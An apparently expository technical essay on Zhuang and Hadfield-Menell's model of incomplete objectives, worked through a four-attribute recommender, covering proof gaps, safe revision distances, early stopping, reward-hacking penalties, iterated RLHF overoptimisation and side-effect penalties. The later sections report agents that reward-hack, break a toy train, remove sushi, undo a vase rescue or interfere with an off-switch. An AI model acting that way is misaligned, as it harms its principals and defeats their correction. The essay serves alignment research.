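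The proxy must also have the right weights. If the recommender's designers gave ad revenue three times its proper weight, making the proxy 3A + B, an efficient agent could raise ad revenue to 2.5 by lowering engagement quality to 1.35. The proxy score would rise by 0.85 and true utility would fall by 0.15, even though the proxy includes the two most sensitive attributes.

### When a mentioned attribute falls

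Step 3 of the proof has a gap. It replaces the sensitivity of every mentioned attribute with the lower number α + γ, which gives a valid lower bound only if all of these attributes rise. If one of them falls, the replacement understates the loss. The same step appears in *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), which is an earlier version of the proofs, and in Hadfield-Menell's thesis. All three versions also show that the mentioned attributes together increase utility, but this gain could be smaller than the loss from the unmentioned ones.

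For example, suppose two mentioned attributes have sensitivities of 10 and 1, and an unmentioned one has a sensitivity of 0.5. The agent takes 1 unit of resource from the most sensitive attribute and 9.1 units from the unmentioned one, and puts all 10.1 into the attribute with sensitivity 1. To first order, the score loses 10 and gains 10.1, so it rises by 0.1. True utility falls by 4.45, because it also includes the loss of 4.55 from the unmentioned attribute.

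Efficiency rules out this move because the agent could have left the most sensitive attribute unchanged and spent 9.1 units on the other. The score would then have risen by 9.1 instead of 0.1, without any attribute changing more than before, and true utility would have risen by 4.55.

The same reasoning works in general. Suppose one mentioned attribute falls while another, less sensitive one rises. Reversing a little of that exchange would raise the score and bring both attributes closer to their starting values, so an efficient agent would not make the full exchange. Any mentioned attribute that falls must therefore be no more sensitive than the mentioned attributes that rise, so resources still flow towards higher sensitivities.

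The error term needs some care, because two mentioned attributes might exchange large amounts while the unmentioned ones give up very little. The quadratic error could then exceed the small gain from the unmentioned attributes. Measuring sensitivities and resource costs at the final state s, instead of at the start, avoids this problem. Concavity of U gives the first of the following inequalities, and convexity of C together with efficiency gives the second:

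U(s) − U(s(0)) ≥ Σ σ_i(s) c_i(s) Δ_i

Σ c_i(s) Δ_i ≥ 0

No error term remains. The rising attributes receive at least as much resource as the falling ones give up, and each unit is worth at least as much after the move as before. If an unmentioned attribute falls, the difference in value is strictly positive near the start. If none falls, true utility equals the score and rises with it. When U is not separable, a fall in the unmentioned attributes can alter the sensitivities of the mentioned ones, but close to s(0) the change is too small to reverse the result. The theorem therefore holds, although the printed proof covers only the case where every mentioned attribute rises.

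### The recommender's first round

At the start, A and B each have a sensitivity of 0.25, compared with 0.074 for C and D, so a principal who can mention only two attributes should choose A and B. With C and D held at 6.78 each, the proxy is A + B + 13.56. The constant doesn't affect the agent's choices, so this proxy is equivalent to the designers' original one, A + B.

Each unit of resource that the agent moves from C or D to A or B earns the principal about 0.25 − 0.074 = 0.176. At the start, one unit of A or B costs 4 units of the budget. Raising both by 0.5 therefore moves 4 units and should add about 0.71 to true utility. The table compares such predictions with the actual gain when the agent draws equally on C and D:

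| Rise in A and B (each) | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2.82 | 2.10 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 5.64 | 1.92 | 3.72 |

Each time the step doubles, the predicted gain doubles and the shortfall at least quadruples. The shortfall is negligible for the smallest step, but for the largest it is about two thirds of the predicted gain. Hadfield-Menell suggests that this may partly explain why optimization tends to work out well in the short term. People design objectives that represent their wishes fairly well in circumstances close to the present, and the objectives go wrong only when the world has changed enough.

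The choice of attributes matters from the first step. If the designers had mentioned diversity and well-being instead, an efficient agent could have raised both from 6.78 to 6.9 by lowering ad revenue and engagement quality to 1.55 each. The score would have risen by 0.24, but true utility would have fallen by 0.67.

The theorem also gives no guarantee when an attribute in the proxy and one left out are equally sensitive. If the designers could mention only one attribute, they would have to choose between A and B, which are tied in this way. An agent with the proxy A could take resources from B, and this transfer would bring no first-order gain to offset the second-order loss. Raising ad revenue to 2.5 in this way would lower true utility by 0.15.

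A principal who can mention up to J_max attributes may mention fewer. If the J_max + 1 most sensitive attributes are not all equally sensitive, sensitivity drops somewhere in the ranking, and the principal can end the list there. If the designers could mention three attributes, for instance, they should still mention only A and B in the first round, since C and D are tied. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of improvement therefore holds until the J_max + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, provided the agent moves only a short distance in each round.

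### Revision as gradient ascent

The NeurIPS referee who discussed speed found a familiar idea behind Theorem 3. The gradient of a function lists how fast it increases with each of its variables, and gradient ascent raises the function by taking small steps in that direction. According to this referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the theorem says roughly that such a step still helps if it uses only the largest components of the gradient. (The referee wrote "gradient descent", which is the same method applied to a function that one wants to lower.)

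The recommender fits this reading exactly if x_i = s_i² stands for the amount of the budget that attribute i uses. True utility is then the sum of the square roots √x_i, the total of the x_i may not exceed 100, and the gradient has the components

∂U/∂x_i = 1/(2√x_i) = 1/(2s_i)

These are the sensitivities. In other words, sensitivity is the gradient of utility with attributes measured in units of resource.

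Optimization researchers have long studied changing only the most promising variables. The Gauss-Southwell rule selects the variable or group of variables with the largest gradient, and *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2016) traces this greedy choice back to Gauss. If the total of the variables must stay constant, an algorithm has to change at least two at a time. *Analyzing and Improving Greedy 2-Coordinate Updates for Equality-Constrained Optimization via Steepest Descent* (2023) proves that changing the greedily chosen pair is then the steepest direction, if the size of a step is the sum of the absolute changes, so spreading a step of the same size over more variables cannot improve the first-order result. For the recommender, this means moving budget from diversity or well-being to ad revenue or engagement quality.

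The choice of attributes also matters more in the principal–agent model than the choice of coordinates does in an ordinary coordinate method. The ordinary method leaves unselected variables unchanged, so a poor selection only slows it down. *Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection* (Nutini and Schmidt, 2015) therefore compares the greedy rule with random selection by speed, and finds the greedy rule faster except in extreme cases. In the principal–agent model, the agent increases the attributes in the proxy by reducing those left out, so a random selection can lower utility, as the proxy C + D did.

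The principal also has less control than an optimization algorithm, because they choose only which attributes may receive resources. The agent decides which unmentioned attributes to take resources from, how to divide those resources and how much to move. Theorem 3 holds because, close to the start, every efficient choice the agent could make raises the principal's utility. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* notes that greedy methods usually have to evaluate the whole gradient. The principal would likewise need to know how sensitive every attribute is, including those that never enter the proxy, and the theorem assumes this knowledge.

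The referee was torn about whether reducing to such simple intuitions was a strength or a weakness of the theorems, and felt that the paper presented its setting as more general than it is. The meta-review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which summarizes the case for accepting the paper, cited its formalization of "accepted lore" as a strength. The gradient reading makes the theorem less surprising, but it also shows where the substantive assumption lies. It is elementary that small uphill steps help, but not that an agent with an incomplete objective will take only uphill steps, which the model guarantees by assuming efficiency.

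### Sufficient but not necessary

Another referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper correctly objected that the submitted version claimed to identify a scenario where interactivity is necessary, but showed only that it is sufficient, and only under strong assumptions. Proving necessity would require showing that the principal cannot gain without interacting, but the principal gains even with a fixed proxy if the agent is too weak to push A and B beyond 5.

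Under Neth's Actual Balance condition, a fixed proxy eventually does harm, so something has to stop, restrain or redirect the agent. But stopping it may be enough, without any change to the objective. For example, if the recommender draws equally on diversity and well-being, the designers can keep the proxy A + B, send OFF when all four attributes reach 5, and get the full value of 20.

Revising the proxy helps when the agent takes a less convenient path, such as draining well-being first. Utility then peaks at 19.51, where A, B and D are all 4.24 and have the same sensitivity of 0.118. If the proxy can include only two attributes, the designers should send OFF, because the three most sensitive attributes are tied and further improvement isn't guaranteed. If it can include three, they can add well-being. Diversity, with a sensitivity of 0.074, is then the only attribute the agent can drain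 to raise its score, and further short rounds can bring utility closer to 20.

In the published abstract, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say they identified a theoretical scenario where some degree of interactivity is "desirable". They conclude that interactivity lets AI agents provide positive utility in theory "if implemented correctly". In one caption, they go further and promise value for the human "even under adversarial assumptions". This holds if the agent takes the worst of the efficient paths, but Proposition 3 shows that it fails if the agent may also waste resources. They also state that they guarantee only some gain over the initial state, not how large it will be.

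## How far the agent may move between revisions

Theorem 3 guarantees a gain only in some neighbourhood of the current state. Proposition 4 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applies this to repeated revision. At the start of each round, the principal builds a new proxy from the J most sensitive attributes and freezes the rest at their current values. If the agent's speed stays below ε and a round lasts δ, the agent can travel at most εδ before the next revision. An efficient agent improves true utility as long as the ball of radius εδ around the current state lies inside Theorem 3's neighbourhood.

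The proof uses little more than the fact that distance equals speed times time. If the agent moves twice as fast, the principal must revise twice as often, and a principal who revises only every k rounds must allow for a distance of kεδ.

The guarantee compares each state with the state at the start of the round, so utility can still fall within the round. If the recommender starts with ad revenue and engagement quality at 2 and raises both to 6.7 in one round, drawing equally on diversity and well-being, utility climbs from 17.56 to 20 and then falls to 17.92. This still counts as an improvement, although the agent has lost most of the gain.

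### What sets the safe distance

The size of the neighbourhood comes from the last inequality in the proof of Theorem 3. As before, r is the largest change in any attribute, every mentioned sensitivity is above α + γ, and every unmentioned one is below α − γ. The constants A₁ and A₂ limit the errors that come from the curvature of C and U. If c_min is the lowest rate at which any attribute uses resources, and the mentioned attributes all rise, rearranging the inequality shows that true utility increases whenever

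r < 2γ × c_min / (A₁(α + γ) + A₂)

The agent can move further between revisions when the gap between the two groups of sensitivities is wide. Strong curvature shortens the safe distance because the sensitivities change quickly as the agent moves.

At the recommender's starting state, this formula limits the change in each attribute to 0.70. This limit is very conservative, and the example is simple enough that we can calculate the exact limit. Let A and B both equal a, and let C and D both equal a larger number d, with the whole budget in use. Suppose the agent raises A and B by a total of y and lowers C and D by a total of x.

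1. The budget stays fully used, so the squares of the four changes add up to 2dx − 2ay.
2. If the principal gains nothing, y is at most x, so this sum is at least 2(d − a)x.
3. The sum is also at most x² + y², and therefore at most 2x². Together with step 2, this means that x is at least d − a.
4. The squared distance is therefore at least 2(d − a)².

Every efficient move shorter than √2 × (d − a) must then raise true utility, whichever attributes the agent drains.

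| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | True utility | Gap in sensitivities | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 17.56 | 0.176 | 6.76 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 | 0.089 | 4.81 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 | 0.039 | 2.59 |
| 4.5 | 5.45 | 19.91 | 0.019 | 1.35 |
| 4.9 | 5.10 | 19.996 | 0.004 | 0.28 |

The safe step shrinks as the principal recovers value. If the agent draws equally on C and D, a move helps until A and B reach the value that C and D had at the start of the round. When A and B start at 2, raising them to any value up to 6.78 helps, but when they start at 4.9, the limit is 5.10.

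### Steps of a fixed length

Suppose the agent raises A and B by 0.7 in every round. Utility goes from 17.56 to 18.47, 19.20, 19.72 and 19.98, and then drops to 19.89. The last step takes A and B from 4.8 to 5.5, past the limit of 5.19. A final step half that size would have raised utility to 19.99.

After the overshoot, diversity and well-being are the most sensitive attributes, so the principal switches the proxy to C + D. The next step of 0.7 restores utility to 19.99, and the one after that lowers it to 19.86. If the principal keeps following the rule, utility swings between about 19.8 and 20 without settling.

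Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep δ fixed, but the safe radius in the recommender falls to zero as the J + 1 most sensitive attributes approach a tie. For any fixed εδ, the distance the agent can travel per round, the guarantee therefore ends a little before the tie, when utility is about (εδ)²/20 below its maximum. If that distance is 1, the shortfall is 0.05. Halving the distance cuts the shortfall to a quarter but roughly doubles the number of rounds. To reach the tie, the principal would have to keep shortening the rounds or slowing the agent.

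### Step sizes and trust regions

Optimization theory has similar conditions. Gradient ascent moves a point by the gradient times a step size η. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, any step with η below 2/L is sure to increase the function, unless the gradient is already zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a stricter limit of 1/(2L) to prove that its training algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is small, up to estimation error. As in Theorem 3, the first-order gain has to exceed the error from curvature.

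Even with a constant η, gradient ascent takes shorter steps near a maximum because the gradient shrinks there. Nothing similar slows the agent in Proposition 4, which may move at full speed however little there is left to gain.

Trust-region methods are a closer match because they limit the distance directly. After each step, the algorithm compares the actual gain with the gain it predicted, and reduces the permitted distance if the prediction was poor. The recommender's designers could apply the same test. In the first round, raising A and B by 0.5 would deliver nearly all of the predicted gain. Raising them by 4 would deliver only about a third of the gain predicted for that move, which would suggest that the next round should be much shorter. A trust-region algorithm can also reject a bad step and return to the previous point, whereas the principal must continue from the state the agent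 has produced.

### Where the guarantee lapses

Shorter rounds do not prevent losses once too many attributes are tied in sensitivity. Suppose the recommender starts at (2, 2, 6.32, 7.21) and the agent, with the proxy A + B, draws only on diversity until it reaches (4, 4, 4, 7.21). Utility is then 19.21, and three attributes have the same sensitivity of 0.125. If the proxy can mention only two attributes, it must omit one of the three, which the agent may then drain instead of well-being, which is plentiful. Raising A and B by just 0.1 each at the expense of diversity would lower utility by 0.008, and a smaller step would still lower it, though by less.

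The rule therefore guarantees no further gain, although a better allocation would add another 0.79. The agent might happen to draw on well-being and increase utility, but the principal cannot count on it. The unrecovered value can be much larger. At (1, 1, 1, 9.85), the same three attributes are tied and utility is only 12.85.

A proxy that can include three attributes removes the obstacle in this example. In general, if the proxy can include all attributes but one, the guarantee fails only when all L sensitivities are equal. If the budget is fully used, the state where they are equal is the best one, so no value is lost. The stall is a problem for principals who have to leave out at least two attributes, unless the agent can hold some of them fixed.

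### Early stopping in reinforcement learning

The recommender's designers can calculate a safe distance because they know every sensitivity. Designers who train systems by reinforcement learning usually know less. Training adjusts such a system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. Researchers have derived limits on training from rough estimates of how far the proxy reward might be from the true one.

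Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. Total reward is a linear function on this solid, so the proxy and the true reward each have a fixed direction of steepest increase. If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy through the interior also increases the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it. The new direction may reduce the true reward because, as in the recommender, feasibility forces a trade-off.

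Suppose the designers know that the angle is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a change of policy could lower some true reward within that angle if and only if

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

where the vector is first projected onto the space that contains the solid. The designers should stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below this threshold. In the interior, the steepest path gains exactly the length of the vector per unit of distance. With θ at 30 degrees, training therefore stops once the proxy rises at less than half that rate.

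Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated decision problems. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments without the rule, and in none with it. Because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle θ, it often stops too soon. The average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. The median loss was about 0.1% in the randomly generated problems, but over 40% in an environment where the agent walks near a cliff. If the designers underestimate θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

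This method leaves the proxy unchanged and limits how far training goes. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues combine it with revision. Whenever the test fails, an oracle supplies a better proxy and a smaller bound on the angle, and the algorithm continues. They prove that this process ends at the best policy for the true reward if the angle shrinks to zero. The algorithm resembles Proposition 4 because revision happens exactly when the current proxy stops being safe. It avoids the stall by assuming that the proxies become arbitrarily accurate, whereas every proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model stays incomplete. Karwowski and colleagues report no experiments with the combined algorithm.

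### Limits on distance from a reference policy

Another approach lets training continue but penalizes distance from a policy that already behaves acceptably. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers pick proxies that track the true reward under ordinary behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow when people drive normally, but a system that optimizes it can learn to block motorway on-ramps, which speeds up traffic already on the motorway and leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely.

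Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and p the proxy gain over that policy, measured in standard deviations. (The paper writes r for the correlation.) Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (p − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²)

where the true gain is also in standard deviations. The χ² divergence is large when the new policy often reaches combinations of state and action that are rare under the reference policy. The bound requires that the new policy never reach combinations the reference policy never visits.

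An improvement is certain as long as √χ² is below p/√(1 − ρ²). For a proxy gain p of 1.2, the limit is 2 if the correlation ρ is 0.8, and 1.5 if it is 0.6. The agent can therefore safely move farther with a better proxy, much as it can with a wider gap in sensitivities in Proposition 4.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this kind in five environments. One of them used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score highly on a reward model that predicts people's preferences. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs:

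| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on states and actions (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
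| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The KL penalty, which is standard in RLHF, compares only the probabilities of actions in each state. This can miss large differences in outcomes. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the reference policy, but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. (For the language model, the two ways of measuring distance coincide, so its two penalties differ only in the formula.)

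The pandemic environment is the most relevant to incomplete objectives, because its proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. The χ² penalty prevented the collapse to −29.57, but it achieved only about a ninth of the improvement that training on the true reward did, compared with about 85% in the traffic and insulin environments. A plausible reason is that a limit on distance can stop the agent from making something the proxy omits much worse, but gives it no incentive to make it better.

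These figures are also somewhat flattering, since they use the best penalty strength for each method. As Liu and colleagues object, designers cannot choose the strength by its effect on a true reward they do not know. Their own method trains the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It yields the bound

true gain ≥ ρp − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − p²)

This bound is at least as high as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, but both reach zero at √χ² = p/√(1 − ρ²). The newer analysis therefore gives a sharper estimate of the gain or loss at a given distance, but it doesn't extend the distance within which a gain is certain.

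In the traffic environment, Liu and colleagues improved the worst-case result from about −19,600 under the earlier method to −268, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0. The gain in true reward fell from 16.9 standard deviations to 12.7. In the pandemic environment, the earlier method ended 1.04 below the reference policy and the new one 1.25 above it. The new method's worst-case results were still negative in all five environments, so each policy would do worse than the reference under some reward with the assumed correlation.

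A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did better, with worst cases of +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic. But its guarantee depended on the list of features being complete. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with features that the proxy had left out, such as commuting time and political cost, the results fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

The method is also sensitive to the assumed correlation. The tomato-watering robot achieved a true reward of 8.24 with an assumed correlation of 0.4 but 0.16 with 0.7, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from a sample of cases with known true rewards, and using the lower end of the confidence interval to be more cautious.

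### Revising a learned reward in rounds

Iterated RLHF revises the reward, whereas penalties on distance leave it unchanged. After each round of training, developers collect preferences about the model's latest outputs, train a new reward model on them, and optimize again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of human judges, and much smaller models learned to imitate it from its preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. The training also included a weak KL penalty, so the experiment combined revision with a mild limit on distance.

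Revising the reward model helped. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the original policy kept positive scores even at large distances from it. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest ones. For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

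The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, using a sample of old and new preferences, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score no higher than zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a mixture of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average, but did not fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

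In the recommender, an overshoot from 19.98 to 19.89 is harmless because the next proxy moves the resources back. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that a trained policy can be harder to repair, which makes it more important to keep each round short. Developers can discard a damaged policy and reload the old one, but reloading a deployed recommender does not restore the community well-being it has worn down.

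Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated revision need not converge. An existing theorem on models that influence their own future data guarantees convergence to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the outputs it scores next. Optimization generally breaks this condition, since a slightly different reward can produce a very different policy. Proposition 4 avoids the problem by assuming that, under any new proxy, the agent can move no further than εδ before the principal looks again.

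## Keeping unmentioned attributes as they are

Short rounds protect the principal by limiting how far the agent can move. Another restriction lets the agent move as far as it likes, but only in the attributes that the proxy mentions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an agent that obeys this restriction an impact-minimizing robot. It keeps every unmentioned attribute k at its starting value:

s_k(t) = s_k(0) at all times t

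The principal uses the same kind of proxy as in Theorem 3, which is true utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their current values. Proposition 2 states that the score then equals true utility in every state the agent can reach. The proof is a substitution:

U(s) = U(s_J, s_K) = U(s_J, s_K(0)) = Ũ(s_J)

Any rise in the score therefore raises true utility by the same amount. A NeurIPS referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper fairly called this "more a definition than a theorem". But the result no longer requires the agent to be efficient, the rounds to be short, or the principal to mention particular attributes. It depends entirely on the agent's ability to keep the unmentioned attributes unchanged.

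The gain under Proposition 2 can be small. Suppose the recommender's designers again mention ad revenue (A) and engagement quality (B). The agent can no longer take resources from diversity (C) or well-being (D), so it has only the unused 0.06 of the budget. It raises A and B from 2 to 2.008 each, which adds 0.016 to true utility. For the agent to add more, the designers must also mention an attribute it can take resources from.

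### Two attributes at a time

Proposition 5 uses this to give a rule for revising the objective. In each round, the principal mentions only the most and least sensitive attributes, breaking ties arbitrarily, and the agent holds all the others at their current values. The state then converges to the principal's optimum, or to the set of optimal states if there are several. This is the strongest result in the model, since Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 guarantee only some improvement.

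At the recommender's starting state, A and B tie for the highest sensitivity, and C and D for the lowest. Suppose the designers pick A and C first:

| State | A | B | C | D | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 17.56 |
| After round 1 (proxy mentions A and C) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6.78 | 18.78 |
| After round 2 (proxy mentions B and D) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Two rounds recover all but about a millionth of the missing value, a remainder too small to show in the rounded figures. The agent can run each round to the end, because utility rises with the score until A and C reach their best split. No step is too long, and utility does not swing around the optimum as it did with fixed-length steps.

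Wrong weights are still costly. Tripling the weight on ad revenue in round 1 would cut the gain from 1.22 to 0.17.

The rule also works at (1, 1, 1, 9.85), where Proposition 4 stalled for a principal limited to two attributes. Three rounds are enough:

| State | A | B | C | D | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.85 | 12.85 |
| After round 1 (A and D) | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
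| After round 2 (B and D) | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| After round 3 (C and A) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Most starting states take longer to settle, but for this simple recommender we can bound the rate. Each completed round replaces the largest and smallest shares of the budget with their average. If those shares differ by R, this lowers the sum of squared deviations from an equal split by R²/2. With L attributes, that sum is at most LR²/4 before the round, so each round removes at least a fraction 2/L of it. The sum at least halves every round with four attributes, but with 400 the guaranteed reduction is only 0.5% per round, so a principal who never mentions more than two attributes may need very many rounds.

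### Why the state converges to the optimum

The proof has four steps:

1. By Proposition 2, utility never falls during a round. It cannot exceed its maximum over the feasible states, so it approaches some limit.
2. Let s\* be a state whose utility equals that limit. If two sensitivities differed at s\*, a proxy that mentioned the highest and the lowest would let the agent raise utility above the limit. The same would happen if some of the budget were unused. At s\*, all sensitivities must therefore equal some number α, and C(s\*) = 0.
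3. Take any other feasible state s′. Because C is convex,

0 ≥ C(s′) − C(s\*) ≥ Σ (∂C/∂s_i) × (s′_i − s\*_i)

4. Because U is concave and ∂U/∂s_i = α × ∂C/∂s_i for every attribute,

U(s′) − U(s\*) ≤ Σ (∂U/∂s_i) × (s′_i − s\*_i) = α × Σ (∂C/∂s_i) × (s′_i − s\*_i) ≤ 0

The derivatives are those at s\*. No feasible state is better than s\*, so s\* is optimal. (The main text of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell swaps ∂U and ∂C in steps 3 and 4, while *Avoiding the Midas Touch* has them the right way round.)

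Only the last two steps need concavity and convexity. Without them, a state with equal sensitivities might be better than nearby states without being the best overall. Compactness, which guaranteed unlimited loss under a fixed proxy, here guarantees that a best state exists.

One assumption in Step 2 that the proposition does not state is that the least sensitive attribute can still fall. Suppose a regulation sets the lower bound of well-being at 7, and the recommender starts at (2, 2, 6.56, 7) with the whole budget in use. Well-being is the least sensitive attribute, so the principal mentions it together with A or B. The agent cannot lower well-being and has no unused budget, so the state stays the same and the principal faces the same choice in the next round. Utility remains at 17.56, although (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7) would give 19.37. The proof works if the optimum and the states on the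 way to it lie away from the lower bounds. Otherwise, the principal should pick the least sensitive attribute that can still fall.

Step 2 also assumes that the agent's gains do not keep shrinking toward zero. The protocol requires the agent to approach the highest score only in a round that lasts forever, so the agent may slow down from round to round. For example, it could raise A to 2.5 in the first round, B to 2.75 in the second and A to 2.875 in the third, with each round ending half as far from 3 as the one before. Utility would then rise forever without passing 18.81. Requiring some minimum progress, such as a tenth of the available gain in every round, would rule this out.

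Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that Proposition 5 requires the assumptions of both the impact-minimizing robot and the efficient, interactive one. The proof uses fewer assumptions, since it doesn't rely on efficiency or a speed limit. From the interactive model, it uses only the principal's ability to observe the state and replace the proxy.

Keeping the unmentioned attributes fixed is difficult. In the recommender, the true gain equals the rise in the score minus the total fall in those attributes. Small falls do little harm in round 1, when the score rises by 1.22, but near the optimum there is almost no gain left to offset them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

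### The growing tree

Another NeurIPS referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that keeping attributes constant is often the wrong goal. If a tree is growing and the proxy omits its height, for example, an agent that must keep the height constant has to keep cutting the tree. The referee concluded that the proposal suits only environments where nothing changes except through the agent's actions, and still held this view after the authors' reply.

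In an experiment from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a toy train corresponds to the tree. A simulated robot had to cross a room where the train ran along a track. When its reward penalized any departure from the room's initial features, the robot immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in one place.

This problem does not appear in the model because the state changes only when the agent changes it, so "unchanged" and "as if the agent had done nothing" mean the same thing. In a world that also changes on its own, the second requirement is more sensible. Let n_k(t) be the value that attribute k would have at time t if the agent had done nothing. An agent that keeps s_k(t) = n_k(t) lets the tree grow. If the proxy uses these values for the unmentioned attributes, the substitution in Proposition 2 still works, and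 the score again equals true utility.

However, the guarantee is now relative to what would have happened without the agent, which may be worse for the principal than the starting state. Somebody also has to predict n_k(t), which nobody can observe once the agent has started to act.

### Choosing a baseline

Researchers usually turn these requirements into a penalty. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a constant times the distance between the current state and a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small grid worlds.

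The agent interferes when the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline. In one environment, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Eating is irreversible, so the agent took the sushi off the belt under two of the three distance measures tested. Without any penalty, it mostly left the sushi alone.

The inaction baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, removes this incentive but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In a second environment, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. Under most of the measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

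The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent then pays once for the rescue and gains nothing by undoing it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this baseline and tested it against the alternatives:

| Baseline | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Leaves a moving pallet alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Leaves its off-switch alone |
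|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | yes | yes | no |
| Starting state | yes | no | yes | no |
| Inaction | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Comparing only the next moment would miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt. Both groups therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing afterward.

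Doing nothing is not always safe, either. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. They also argue that an agent should sometimes undo its own effects. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. But the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. They conclude that no existing baseline separates useful undoing from harmful undoing.

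### Preserving options instead of values

The distance measure determines what the penalty protects. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability counts lost options:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states x, s′ is the baseline state, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is larger than the penalty for breaking one because more states become unreachable. A simpler measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline gives both cases the same penalty.

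Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

where Q_i is the most reward of type i that the agent could collect after that action. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble what the designer wants. In the crate environment, five randomly generated ones were enough to prevent the side effect, which suggests that the ability to pursue one goal is often linked to the ability to pursue others.

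This approach suits a principal who expects to revise the objective, because keeping options open preserves what a later revision could achieve. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward, watch the agent optimize it and correct their mistakes. A correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment.

Unlike the approach in Proposition 2, relative reachability does not preserve value in the meantime. Every change in the recommender is reversible, so relative reachability without discounting for delay would never impose a penalty. An agent with the fixed proxy A + B could still lower utility to 14.14, and the principal could recover the lost utility only by noticing the loss and changing the proxy.

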